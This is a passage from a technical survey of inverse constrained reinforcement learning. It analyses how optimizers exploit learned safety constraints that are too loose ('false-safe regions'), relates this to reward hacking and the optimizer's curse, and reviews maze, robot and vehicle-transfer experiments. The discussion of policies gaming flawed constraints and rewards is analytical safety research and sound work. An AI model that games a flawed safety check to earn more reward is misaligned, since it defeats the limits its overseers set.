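If p is 10%, the detour raises the probability that each cell is unsafe to 37%. If p is 50%, the probability rises to 57%, and if p is 90%, it stays at about 90%. From the same demonstration, one learner therefore rates each cell as probably safe and another rates it as almost certainly unsafe. If a cell's safety would not affect the expert's route, its probability stays at exactly p.

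An uninformative prior is also a default. If it makes every set of forbidden cells equally likely, each cell starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden. After the detour, the average feasibility score of each corridor cell is 3/7, or 0.43, although all three are unsafe and should score 0. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that earlier Bayesian methods use the average constraint, which isn't guaranteed to be as strict as the true one.

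For continuous states, Liu and colleagues developed variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning. For each state-action pair, their network outputs two positive numbers, u and v, that define a Beta distribution over scores from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (feasible). The distribution's mean is u/(u + v), and it clusters more tightly around that mean as u + v grows. Training penalizes the distribution for moving away from a fixed Beta prior. A prior with u = 9 and v = 1 has a mean of 0.9 and pulls scores toward feasible, while swapping the two numbers pulls them toward forbidden.

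But Liu and colleagues approximate this penalty by summing it over the state-action pairs in the dataset, so the prior directly affects only those pairs. The same is true of the sparsity regularizer, which they say their penalty extends. In the corridor calculation, a cell without evidence keeps its prior probability, but in the neural version the network extrapolates u and v for unvisited states, and these values may be far from the prior.

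### Which errors show up

Both kinds of error can go unnoticed in the task that produced the demonstrations. In the grid experiments of Liu and colleagues, policies could match the expert even though the constraint forbade too many cells, because they had no reason to enter the wrongly forbidden ones. A false-safe region can also go unnoticed if policies have no reason to enter it.

The difference appears when the task changes. An overly strict constraint then lowers the reward, which the learner can measure. The robot takes a long way around or never reaches its goal. In the transfer tests of Anwar and colleagues, for example, two baselines broke no constraints but earned less reward than a policy that ignored the constraints. Strictness can also cause harm. When Liu and colleagues required a simulated car to stay at least 40 or 60 meters from other vehicles, it often drove off the road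 to keep its distance, though this failure was easy to see.

An overly loose constraint produces no such signal. The maze map with 15 extra wall cells has an overlap of 0.71 with the true map. A map with no extra wall cells but ten real ones missing would score about the same, at 0.72. Since the walls are three cells thick, the missing cells could form three tunnels. A policy that used one would reach its goal sooner and earn more reward, at an estimated cost near zero, so it would look better on the learner's own measurements.

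## How optimization finds underestimated costs

A learner that knows only its own map cannot tell that a policy is using a tunnel through a missing wall. A researcher who built the maze can, because the researcher knows the true cost. Let Ĉ(π) be the average total cost that the constraint network assigns to a policy π, C(π) the policy's average total true cost, J(π) its average total reward, and α the budget. The policy exploits the constraint if it meets three conditions:

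- Ĉ(π) ≤ α, so it stays within the budget according to the network
- C(π) > α, so it really exceeds the budget
- J(π) is above the best safe return, the most that any policy can earn while its true cost stays within α

In theory, the reward condition implies the true-cost condition, but measuring both is still useful. Researchers usually have to estimate the best safe return by training a policy against the true cost, and if that training doesn't find the best safe policy, another safe policy may earn more than the estimate. The reward condition also misses some unsafe policies, because a badly trained policy can cross a forbidden area and still earn less than the best safe policy.

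The same budget has to apply to both costs. In the corridor example, the forbidden route takes four moves and the safe one takes six. Suppose the network correctly gives the corridor a cost of 1, but the solver has a budget of 0.1 because it cannot work with a budget of zero. A policy may then use the corridor in one episode out of ten, which raises its average reward from −6 to −5.8. This breaks a hard rule because of the slack in the budget, even though the network's cost is correct.

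### Violations with other causes

Random dynamics can cause violations even if the network is accurate. A gust of wind may push a robot into a forbidden cell that the network scores correctly, and a lucky episode may earn more than the best safe policy earns on average. The three conditions therefore use averages over many episodes.

Another cause is that the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on the estimated cost, has not finished updating. After each policy, the solver adds η(Ĉ(π) − α) to λ, where η is a step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. In the corridor example, the policy takes the forbidden route while −4 − λ > −6, or until λ reaches 2. With a step size η of 0.1 and a budget α of 0.1, λ grows by 0.09 per update, so the first 23 policies take the forbidden route. After that, λ drops by 0.01 for each policy that takes the long way and rises by 0.09 for each one that does not,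 so about one policy in ten still takes the forbidden route.

In the theory of Kim and colleagues, the constrained solver returns a random mixture of all its policies, which averages out these swings. In their experiments, they dampen the swings with an update that also responds to the current excess cost and its rate of change. A policy taken at the wrong moment in a swing has an estimated cost of 1, far above the budget, because the solver has not yet corrected a violation that the network already detects.

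Most solvers also train a cost critic, a separate network that predicts the total future cost from a given state and action. The critic can underestimate this total even when the environment reports every cost correctly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) traces this to how solvers choose low-cost actions. Suppose three actions all lead to a future cost of 10, and the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the three predictions averages about 9.15. When the critic learns the preceding state's cost from this minimum, the underestimate spreads to earlier states.

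Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for two common solvers, and found that the predictions were consistently too low. They brought the bias close to zero by raising the predicted cost near states stored in the agent's memory as unsafe. Adding a constant to every prediction worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

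This remedy depends on a correct cost signal. In a false-safe region, the constraint network outputs a cost near zero, so a better critic would only predict the wrong cost more accurately. To find which network is wrong, researchers can add up the constraint network's costs over complete rollouts. The critic is wrong if this sum exceeds the budget but its prediction does not, and the constraint network is wrong if the sum is within the budget but the true cost is not.

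### One error among many routes

Suppose a task has n unsafe routes that pay more than the best safe one, and the network has a 1% chance of rating each of them safe. If the errors are independent, the probability that it rates at least one of them safe is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a network has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each unsafe route as safe, the probability that it misjudges at least one is 10% for 10 routes, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. One such error is enough for the optimizer to find an unsafe route that the network accepts, so a violation can be almost certain despite the low error rate. To keep the probability at 10% with 500 routes, the network could misjudge only about one route in 5,000.

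The 1% rate is only an illustration. Using one rate for all routes probably understates errors far from the training data, where they are likely to be more common.

Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic, because routes that pass through the same gap in a wall depend on the same scores, and a neural network tends to score neighboring states alike. If the 500 routes fall into 10 groups, and the network misjudges either a whole group or none of it, the probability of at least one false-safe route drops to about 10%. If all the errors coincide, it is 1% no matter how many routes there are. But the average number of wrongly approved routes is five in all these cases. When all the errors coincide, for example, one network in 100 would approve all 500 routes and the others would approve none.

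High average accuracy offers little protection because the optimizer does not pick routes at random. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a learned reward for a text generator. The generator produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. The learned reward correctly scores the better ordinary output above the other, but it gives its highest score to the third output, which is the worst. A check on typical outputs would suggest that the reward is useful, but strong optimization would make the generator favor the third output.

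The damage an error does also depends on how hard the optimizer searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of drawing n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest on a flawed reward, for n up to 4,096. With one such reward, increasing n first raised the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowered it toward 0.10 as selection converged on a single bad output. With another, the average true reward fell from the start. These exact calculations use a small set of outputs and no safety constraint, but they suggest that a constraint network can look adequate with a weak optimizer and fail with a stronger one.

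### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in decision analysis. When someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

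With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. The cost critic's minimum fell short by the same amount, because choosing the lowest cost is equivalent to choosing the highest value with the signs reversed. With 30 equally good options, the expected disappointment would be about 2. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation (2007), the disappointment for three options is 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart.

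Estimation errors have worse consequences under a safety constraint. When the options are one unit apart, the decision maker still picks the best one 73% of the time, and a wrong choice may do little harm. But an unsafe route with a true cost of 1 can meet a budget of 0.1 only if its estimate is at least 0.9 too low. The network therefore greatly underestimates the cost of every unsafe route that meets the budget, even if its errors average zero over all routes.

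Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". For a constraint, the adjustment depends on how many of the high-reward routes are safe. Suppose a new task has 1,000 routes with higher reward than the best one already known to be safe, and only 20 of them are safe. If the network approves all 20 and 1% of the other 980, it approves about 30 routes, of which only about two-thirds are safe. This calculation requires knowing the share of safe routes, which cannot be learned from safe demonstrations.

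### A new task in the corridor

All three corridor cells, A, B and C, are unsafe. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the trained network estimates a cost of 0.99 for B and 0.05 each for A and C. This network works perfectly on the original task because the whole corridor has a feasibility of 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.01. Its estimated cost is therefore about 0.99, which is over budget, so the robot takes the long way around.

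Now someone opens a side door between B and C, and a new task sends the robot from this door to the goal. The route through C takes two moves, and the only other route takes five. The learned policy always crosses C, for a return of −2, with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a true cost of 1. The best safe return is −5, or −4.7 for a policy that uses the whole budget of 0.1 by crossing C in one episode out of ten. The learned policy therefore meets all three conditions for exploitation, and λ falls to zero because the estimated cost is below the budget.

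A tighter budget would not solve the problem. With a budget of 0.04, the robot could still cross C in four episodes out of five. On a longer task, the same budget could rule out the expert's own behavior, because a trajectory of 1,000 steps that each score 0.9999 has an estimated cost of about 0.095.

On the original task, a policy that gets more reward than an optimal expert is probably exploiting an error in the network. This warning sign is less clear when the expert is imperfect, because a safe policy can also get more reward than that expert. On the new task, there is no expert reward to compare with.

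### How far the comparison with reward hacking goes

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a flawed reward function while failing at the real goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often see it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Anwar and colleagues present learned constraints as a way to prevent reward hacking. In one of their grid worlds, an agent is supposed to drive around a track and gets three points whenever it moves onto a marked tile. An unconstrained agent earns more than the expert by stepping back and forth on one tile. A constraint learned from an expert who drives around the track stops this.

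But the constraint can also be hacked, because a policy trained with a multiplier λ maximizes a partly learned reward function, r(s, a) − λĉ(s, a), where ĉ is the estimated cost. If the true cost is c, this function overstates the value of a step by λ(c − ĉ). With λ = 10, crossing C should lower the objective by 10 but lowers it by only 0.5. This fits the definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which requires a state-action pair whose learned reward is far above its true reward.

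*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that learning a constraint and learning a reward can be the same problem. The theorem applies when multiplying any candidate cost function by a non-negative number gives another candidate. Training can then absorb the Lagrange multiplier λ into the cost, which removes one of the three nested optimizations. If the candidate rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the constraint problem. A network with scores between 0 and 1 does not qualify, because a cost of 0.8 cannot double. Hugessen and colleagues therefore set no fixed limit on the cost.

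Overall, the researchers' simpler method matched or beat an established method that uses a multiplier on five simulated robots. They also used a different algorithm to train the policies, so they do not conclude that their approach is always better.

Despite this equivalence, exploiting a constraint differs from hacking a reward in what attracts the policy. An error in a learned reward can itself attract the policy, and a larger error attracts it more. An underestimated cost only removes a penalty, and once the total cost is below the budget, lowering it further gains nothing. The task reward therefore has to attract the policy to the error. A false-safe region is harmless for a task if entering it doesn't help the policy earn more task reward. Even in a learned reward, an overestimate alone is not enough to be dangerous. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) locates the danger of reward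 hacking where the learned reward ranks a bad output above the best one.

Another difference is that the multiplier λ can change with the task. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare transferring a learned cost with transferring a learned correction to the reward. In the original corridor, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough to keep the robot out, because the corridor saves two moves. If a new task places a five-point bonus in B, the same fixed penalty no longer keeps the robot out. With a learned cost, λ can rise until the penalty outweighs the bonus. They prove that a reward correction can lose its effect in this way, while a transferred cost preserves safety in critical regions that the old and new environments share. Learning a cost takes more data, however. Their upper bound on the number of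 samples is larger for costs by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

A flexible multiplier does not help with false-safe regions and can make their effect worse. Crossing C has an estimated cost of 0.05. With λ fixed at 100, the penalty would be 5, more than the three moves the robot saves, so the robot would avoid C. With a flexible λ and a budget of 0.1, the estimated cost is within budget, so λ drops to zero and the cost no longer affects the robot's choice.

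### What alternating training guarantees

The main reply to this argument is that alternating training corrects false-safe regions once policies enter them. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, which limits a simulated robot's speed, the policy's total true cost exceeded the expert's by 244 after the first round of training and by 22 after the tenth.

Qadri and colleagues prove that a single round leaves no false-safe region if the optimization is exact and both the expert and the policy act with some randomness. The unconstrained policy then visits every reachable state, the expert visits every state from which failure is still avoidable, and the best possible classifier perfectly separates the states the expert visits from those only the policy visits. But a batch of 1,000 real rollouts has a 37% chance of missing a state that the policy reaches once in 1,000 rollouts on average.

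Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers a more realistic procedure with many rounds. In each round, the solver finds the highest-reward policy whose estimated cost is no higher than the expert's. The learner then chooses a new constraint that gives all the policies found so far the largest possible penalty relative to the expert. A regularizer keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly.

After the last round, one can ask which single constraint would have separated all these policies from the expert best. The regret ε̄ measures how much better, per time step and on average, that constraint would have done than the ones the learner used. For episodes of T steps and an expert policy π_E, the theorem says that at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy π with

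J(π) ≥ J(π_E) and C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + ε̄T.

The reward part holds because the expert's own behavior always satisfies the limit, so the solver finds a policy with at least as much reward as the expert. For the safety part, each policy costs no more than the expert under the constraint it was trained on. If it costs more than the expert under the true constraint, then the learned constraint underestimated its cost relative to the expert's. This difference adds to the regret, provided that the true constraint is among the candidates. The policies' average excess cost is therefore at most ε̄T, so at least one policy has an excess cost of at most ε̄T.

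The regret approaches zero with enough rounds. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the regret is 0.001, the policy's true cost can exceed the expert's by at most 1, which could be a single forbidden step.

A proof supports this reply, but it does not identify which of the learned constraints is good. Kim and colleagues choose the one that does best on validation data, without access to the true cost. The last constraint learned may be a poor choice, as in the obstacle experiment, where the network forgot part of what it had learned. The theorem also assumes an exact solver and a convex set of candidate constraints, which neural networks do not generally form, and it ignores errors from limited samples.

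Even on the same task, a different solver can expose errors in the learned constraint. If the policies used in training search poorly, they may never find an unsafe shortcut that the network scores as safe, so the network is never trained on it. A stronger optimizer may then find the shortcut once the network is frozen. Kim and colleagues save time by first training each policy to imitate the expert, which may keep the search close to the demonstrations. This is an inference from their procedure, since they did not test whether it hides errors.

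### A frozen constraint under a new reward

The theorem bounds the true cost of policies that maximize the original reward, but not the error of the learned constraint. For example, on the original task, the corridor network leads to a policy with the expert's reward and no true cost, as the theorem guarantees. With the side door open, the same network lets the robot cross C. The average in the proof includes no policies trained for the new task, so the regret can be zero even when the new policy violates the true constraint in every episode.

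Resuming the alternating training on the new task would require new demonstrations, because a rollout through C is evidence against C only if an expert with the same goal would have avoided it. If the learner compared the new rollouts with the old demonstrations, it would also penalize safe routes that the expert had no reason to take on the old task. Without a simulator, the robot would also have to cross C in the real world to produce the first negative example.

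Training on many tasks extends the guarantee to new tasks from the same distribution, but Kim and colleagues' bound requires a large number of tasks. This number grows with (2T)²/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Training on only a sample of the tasks can add up to 3εT to the true cost. For a 10-step episode (T = 10), limiting this addition to 0.1 requires an ε of 1/300 and about 36 million tasks, before a further logarithmic factor. This is a worst-case figure, but ten tasks were enough to recover the walls in their maze. The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks. If one task in 1,000 rewards the robot for crossing C, and the robot does so every time, the average true cost rises by only 0.001.

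## Experiments that optimize against a learned constraint

Zhang and colleagues' maze experiment comes closest to a direct test of constraint exploitation, because they ran the same planner on the true map and on frozen learned maps. The run on the true map gives an estimate of the best safe return, which most experiments with learned constraints lack.

### Planning through four mazes

A simulated point robot moves around a square by accelerating in any direction. At each time step it loses reward equal to its distance from the goal, plus a small penalty for effort, so shorter routes usually get more reward. The four mazes, called Obstacle, Wide, Disk and Zigzag, have forbidden regions of different shapes. The demonstrations for each maze contain about 30,000 time steps of safe travel.

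Three methods produced maps. ICSDICE looks for behavior that would earn more reward than the expert's and treats it as a sign of forbidden space. SMODICE, an imitation method, gives each state a score, and Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into a map. ICSDICE and SMODICE also received 7,000 time steps of lower-quality behavior, some of which may have crossed forbidden space. CF-KKT, the researchers' own method, uses only the safe demonstrations and its own simulated deviations from them.

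To plan a route, the researchers divided the square into a 61×61 grid. Dijkstra's algorithm found the shortest route through the cells that the map marked as safe, and a feedback controller steered the robot along it. They repeated this from 20 safe starting points. The expert had used the same algorithm and type of controller with the true map, so the planner with the true map is in effect the expert.

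The table gives the average total reward, followed by the share of time steps that the robot spent in forbidden space.

| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2, 1.8% | −45.8, 17.4% | −47.1, 17.5% | −55.6, 4.2% |
| Wide | −70.2, 3.2% | −63.4, 20.0% | −58.2, 22.6% | −68.5, 8.5% |
| Disk | −48.5, 0.0% | −47.1, 14.0% | −46.4, 18.1% | −48.3, 8.0% |
| Zigzag | −68.3, 6.0% | −56.4, 20.9% | −45.6, 23.0% | −62.4, 9.3% |

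In all 12 comparisons, the planner earned more reward and spent more time in forbidden space with a learned map than with the true map. In Wide, Disk and Zigzag, the four maps rank in the same order by reward as by violations. With the ICSDICE map, the planner earned 12.4 points more than with the true map in Obstacle and 11.9 more in Zigzag, but only 1.4 more in Disk, probably because the detour around a disk is short and skipping it saves little.

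The planner reached the goal from 17 to 19 of the 20 starting points on average with the ICSDICE map, compared with 19 or 20 with the true map. Missing the goal should lower the reward, so these failures probably don't explain why the planner earned more with the ICSDICE map.

Zhang and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without learning a map. In Obstacle, its policy spent 12.4% of its time steps in forbidden space, but its reward was −89.7, far below the reward of the planner with the true map. IQ-Learn's policy looks similar to the ICSDICE planner by violation rate alone, but the difference in reward suggests that the policy was clumsy, while the ICSDICE planner was taking shortcuts.

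Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The ICSDICE planner's gain in Wide was 6.8 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0. For CF-KKT, the gain exceeded one standard deviation only in Zigzag. The result for ICSDICE in Obstacle is much clearer, with a gain of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 1.6.

### Other causes of the maze violations

These results are what constraint exploitation would look like, but the experiment also leaves room for other explanations.

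The threshold that turns a network's scores into a map can also create gaps. To compare the learned maps with the true ones, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of points with the highest estimated costs as forbidden. If an obstacle covers 20% of the square, this rule leaves at least a quarter of the obstacle open, even if the network ranks every point correctly. They do not specify the threshold for the planner's maps, so it is unclear how many of the gaps came from the network rather than the threshold. The planner can exploit both kinds of gap, but only those from the network are errors in what the network learned.

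The controller causes some violations itself. Even with the true map, it clipped corners and spent up to 6% of its time steps in forbidden space. Subtracting this rate from the other results would not fully correct for it, because a learned map can have more corners, or corners in different places. Counting the violations in cells that the learned map marked as safe would be a better check, but Zhang and colleagues report only the total number of violations.

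A map can also be too strict in one place and too loose in another. If it marks a real opening as closed, the planner may have to take a route it would not otherwise have used, through a section of wall that the map omits. The violation then depends on both errors, although the planner's objective does not reward entering unsafe space in itself.

Greater overlap between the learned and true maps did not always mean fewer violations. For ICSDICE, the overlap was 0.28 in Obstacle, 0.43 in Disk and 0.60 in Wide, but of these three mazes, the planner violated the constraint most often in Wide. CF-KKT had its highest overlap in Disk, at 0.82, but spent 8.0% of time steps in forbidden space there, compared with 4.2% in Obstacle, where the overlap was 0.59. The mazes differ in shape, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the argument that the location of an error matters more than the average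 accuracy of the map.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a planner that ignores reward. Suppose the obstacle covers 15% of the square and the map forbids another 15%, with an overlap of 0.28. The map then misses a part of the obstacle equal to about 8.5% of the square, or 10% of the area it marks as safe. A robot wandering evenly through that area would spend about 10% of its time in the obstacle without optimizing anything. Only violations above that level would be evidence that the search for short routes leads the planner into the missed areas. The baseline may differ with the actual obstacle sizes, and a planner that has to cross the middle of the maze may enter missed areas more often than a wandering robot does.

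### Robots trained from recordings

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on five simulated robots. The table shows how many time steps per 1,000-step episode broke the true constraint, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
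| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, wall at −3 | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Walker, limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

IQ-Learn broke the constraint in 6.3, 145.3 and 134.1 time steps on the first three tasks, and earned very little reward on the two ant tasks. SMODICE had the fewest violations on Walker but earned much less reward there.

The constraint was also frozen in these tests, but the policies had less opportunity to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues removed the recorded transitions that the constraint network rated as forbidden and trained a policy on the rest, giving more weight to actions that led to high reward. The network therefore affected the policy only by determining which transitions stayed in the training data. If the policy later reached a state outside that data, the network's score for the state had no effect on the policy.

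Violation counts can be misleading, as one of their ablations shows. They trained a version of CF-KKT on the simulated deviations alone, without the loss that uses the demonstrations. It rejected every transition in the lower-quality recordings for all five robots. On the ant task with limited joint speeds, the resulting policy still broke the constraint in 163 of 1,000 time steps, more than any policy in the table. A network that rejects everything has no false-safe regions, so these violations must come from a badly trained policy. On Half-Cheetah and Walker, the resulting policies had no violations, but their reward was about zero.

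The full method's results on Half-Cheetah support the same conclusion. The network gave a random forbidden state a higher estimated cost than a random allowed one 99.3% of the time. It was also stricter than necessary on average, accepting 36% of the transitions in the lower-quality recordings, while the true constraint accepted 51%. The policy still spent 54 of 1,000 time steps behind the wall. Errors in the policy probably explain much of this.

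The reward doesn't show exploitation here either. On the ant task with a speed limit of 0.5, the robot earns its forward speed plus 1 at each time step, minus a penalty for effort, so a policy that never breaks the limit can earn at most 1,500 in 1,000 steps. The ICSDICE policy had many more violations than the CF-KKT policy and earned more reward (1,257 against 1,130), but its average reward is still below that maximum. The best safe return may be well under 1,500, and there is no way to tell whether 1,257 exceeds it without a policy trained on the true constraint.

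The ablations give direct evidence that networks can be too loose. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the demonstrations alone, it accepted more transitions than the true constraint on four of the five tasks. For the ant with a speed limit, it accepted 99% of transitions, although only 77% were safe. By the same measure, the full method was too strict on all five tasks. Depending on the robot, 92% to 100% of the simulated deviations that it treated as evidence of a violation did contain one. Lengthening the deviations from 24 to 48 steps increased violations slightly on both ant tasks and from 54 to 80 time steps with Half-Cheetah.

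In the simpler test of locating an invisible wall at −3, ICSDICE put the wall at −1.23 for Half-Cheetah, which is too strict, and at −3.99 for the ant. The ant's estimate wrongly treats the strip between −3.99 and −3 as safe. The researchers did not train a policy against this estimate, so it is unknown whether the ant would have used the strip.

### A constraint that transferred well

In all these tests, the task stayed the same after the constraint was learned. Anwar and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a frozen constraint guides a new agent, and their results are evidence against expecting failure in every case.

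A constraint was first learned from a simulated ant that could not go past −3 on the horizontal axis, then used to train two new agents. One was the same ant with two of its legs disabled. The other was a point robot that earned reward by moving counterclockwise around a circle with a radius of 10. About 40% of this circle lies in the forbidden area, so the reward gave the robot a strong reason to enter it. In both cases, the policy trained against the learned constraint reached the expert's level and rarely broke the true constraint.

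The conditions favored the learned constraint. The forbidden area has a single straight boundary, and a network that assigns a high cost just behind it will probably do the same farther back. Moving backward is also easier for the ant, so unconstrained rollouts were likely to cross the boundary and provide training examples from beyond it. The new reward then drew the point robot to the same boundary. The experiment therefore did not test whether the network would assign a high cost to a separate danger that training had never reached.

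Anwar and colleagues also simplified the problem for the point robot by retraining the network on only the ant's two position coordinates. They did this because most of the ant's 113 state variables describe its body and have no counterpart in the point robot. This removed many irrelevant variables that the network might otherwise have relied on. The damaged ant is the stricter test in this respect because it kept the original inputs, but its reward was also unchanged.

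The two baselines were too strict after the transfer, although one of them had performed as well as the main method on the original ant task. A good result on that task therefore did not predict how the constraint would perform on a new one, though the failure was safe.

### When the new vehicle has different brakes

Transferring a learned constraint to a different body creates a problem that better data would not fix. Qadri and colleagues proved that the learner may recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, and these depend on what the demonstrating system can do.

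Suppose a car and a truck approach a wall at 20 meters per second. The car can slow down by 8 meters per second every second and the truck by 4. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 25 meters for the car and 50 for the truck. A constraint learned from the car allows a speed of 20 meters per second at any distance of at least 25 meters. A truck moving at that speed 40 meters from the wall satisfies this constraint but can no longer stop in time.

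Whether the truck crashes depends on how far ahead its planner looks. A planner that checks the constraint until the truck stops will find that braking from 40 meters eventually leads into a forbidden state. It will start braking at 50 meters instead, so the car's constraint works for the truck too. But a planner that looks only one second ahead may keep going at full speed until the truck is 45 meters from the wall, where one more second at that speed would bring it to the car's limit of 25 meters. Even if the truck brakes as hard as it can from 45 meters, it will hit the wall at about 6 meters per second.

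Under the truck's constraint, the car would have to stay 50 meters from the wall at the same speed, twice as far as necessary. If it came around a bend with the wall 40 meters ahead, it would already be violating the constraint. No policy could satisfy it from there, although the car could stop with 15 meters to spare.

Qadri and colleagues derive these consequences for a planner that considers the whole future. If the demonstrating system is agile enough to avoid failure from any state outside the failure set, a less agile system can use the constraint learned from it without being overcautious. In the other cases they consider, the new system avoids states that would have been safe, or finds no policy that satisfies the constraint. Their theory predicts too much caution rather than a false-safe region. The crash in the truck example comes from the planner's short horizon.

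They tested which constraints the learner recovers but did not train policies across vehicles. For the test with two simulated cars, they collected demonstrations for about 200 combinations of start and goal. They attribute the remaining errors in the learned constraints to parts of the state space the experts rarely covered. In a real transfer between vehicles, such errors would combine with the change in dynamics, so the prediction of caution may not hold for a trained network.

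One suggested remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several systems and forbid only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With a car and a truck, this would keep the car's limit and drop the truck's extra stopping distance. Adding vehicles with better brakes would bring the combined constraint closer to the wall, but a planner would then have to work out each vehicle's stopping distance. The method would also amplify errors that make a constraint too loose, since a state that any one network wrongly accepts would be allowed for every vehicle.

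### Raising the reward

The 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues compares a learned cost with a fixed learned penalty, and one of its experiments comes close to varying optimization pressure.

The agent crosses a 7×7 grid and receives a reward only at the goal. Both learners inferred the constraint with a goal reward of 1. The researchers then raised the reward in steps to 2. With the fixed penalty, the policy was safe at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. With the learned cost, it was safe at all six.

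Doubling the goal reward clearly shows that a stronger incentive can make a previously adequate learned penalty inadequate, but it tests the learned cost much less than it appears to. Since the goal is the only source of reward, doubling its reward doubles the total reward of every policy, so the policy with the highest reward within a cost budget stays the same. An exact solver that is safe at a goal reward of 1 must also be safe at 2, or at 2 million, even if the learned cost wrongly marks large regions elsewhere as safe.

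The paper's other transfer tests have a similar limitation, because they made the reward larger without drawing the policy toward a different part of the environment. In four grid worlds, the researchers multiplied the goal reward by 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively and raised the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. The learned costs led to safe policies, while the fixed penalties did not. For Half-Cheetah, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations, and the learned cost again transferred better.

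Their safety guarantee is also limited, under a hard constraint, to actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's behavior in both the original and the new task. It does not apply if opening a door makes a dangerous cell attractive for the first time.

Yue and colleagues give a worked example in which a learned cost fails. If we divide out the discount, which is the same for all the numbers, the budget is 0.8 and the true cost of the shortest route is 1. The learner assigns the route a cost of 0.85, which is too low but still over the budget, so it explains why the expert avoids the route. In the new environment, the agent slips sideways in 10% of attempts and misses the costly cell. The estimated cost of the route falls to 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so the learned constraint allows the route even though its true cost, 0.9, is over the budget.

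The agent now takes the shortest route every time, while a policy that respected the true budget could attempt it in at most eight of nine episodes. If the safe policy takes a less rewarding route in the remaining episodes, the agent gets a higher return than the best safe return and meets all three conditions for exploitation. The learned cost was only 15% too low, and that error had no effect until the environment changed. This is a calculation, not a measurement of trained networks.

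### New objects and new walls

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* includes more demanding changes. Its method first infers a single reward that explains the whole demonstration, then splits it into a part that describes the task and a remainder that serves as the constraint. The split is meant to keep the old goal out of the constraint, so that the constraint still makes sense when the goal changes. The designer does not have to supply the task reward but must choose the features used to build it.

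One simulated task was to carry an object on a tray to a goal without tilting the object more than 15 degrees. The methods learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and were tested on 6,000 cases with three kinds of object. The new method reached the goal without violating the constraint in up to 89.1% of cases. With new objects, it outperformed the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%.

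The older method often failed to reach the goal when carrying the tray, which suggests that its learned constraint was too strict or still favored the old task. When following a curved wall and wiping a curved surface, it violated the constraint more often than the new method did. Two other baselines often reached the goal in those two tasks but violated the constraint on the way. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would policies that had learned nothing useful about the constraint.

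Jang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the learned constraints. In a separate set of 100 simulated environments, they measured how strongly each constraint correlated with the true task reward. The correlation was near zero for constraints learned by their method and high for those learned by the other methods. A constraint that contains part of the old task can pull a policy toward the old goal even when the new task gives no reward there. When a policy exploits a false-safe region, by contrast, the new task's reward draws the policy in.

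The frozen constraint was also tested on a real robot arm. After learning from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. It also followed new curved walls while keeping its distance from them. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true constraint rather than from people, so they were cleaner than most human data.

For each new task, the solver limited the estimated cost of each time step to the highest estimated cost of any demonstrated step. This ensures that the constraint allows all the demonstrations. But if the network overestimates the cost of one safe demonstrated step, the limit can rise for every state, and some dangerous states may then pass. The paper does not report the estimated costs of the policies that violated the constraint, so it is unclear whether this happened.

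### Varying the strength of the optimizer

None of these studies varies the amount of optimization against the same frozen constraint while measuring both the estimated and the true cost. Doing so would be the most direct test, and the mazes of Zhang and colleagues already provide most of what it needs.

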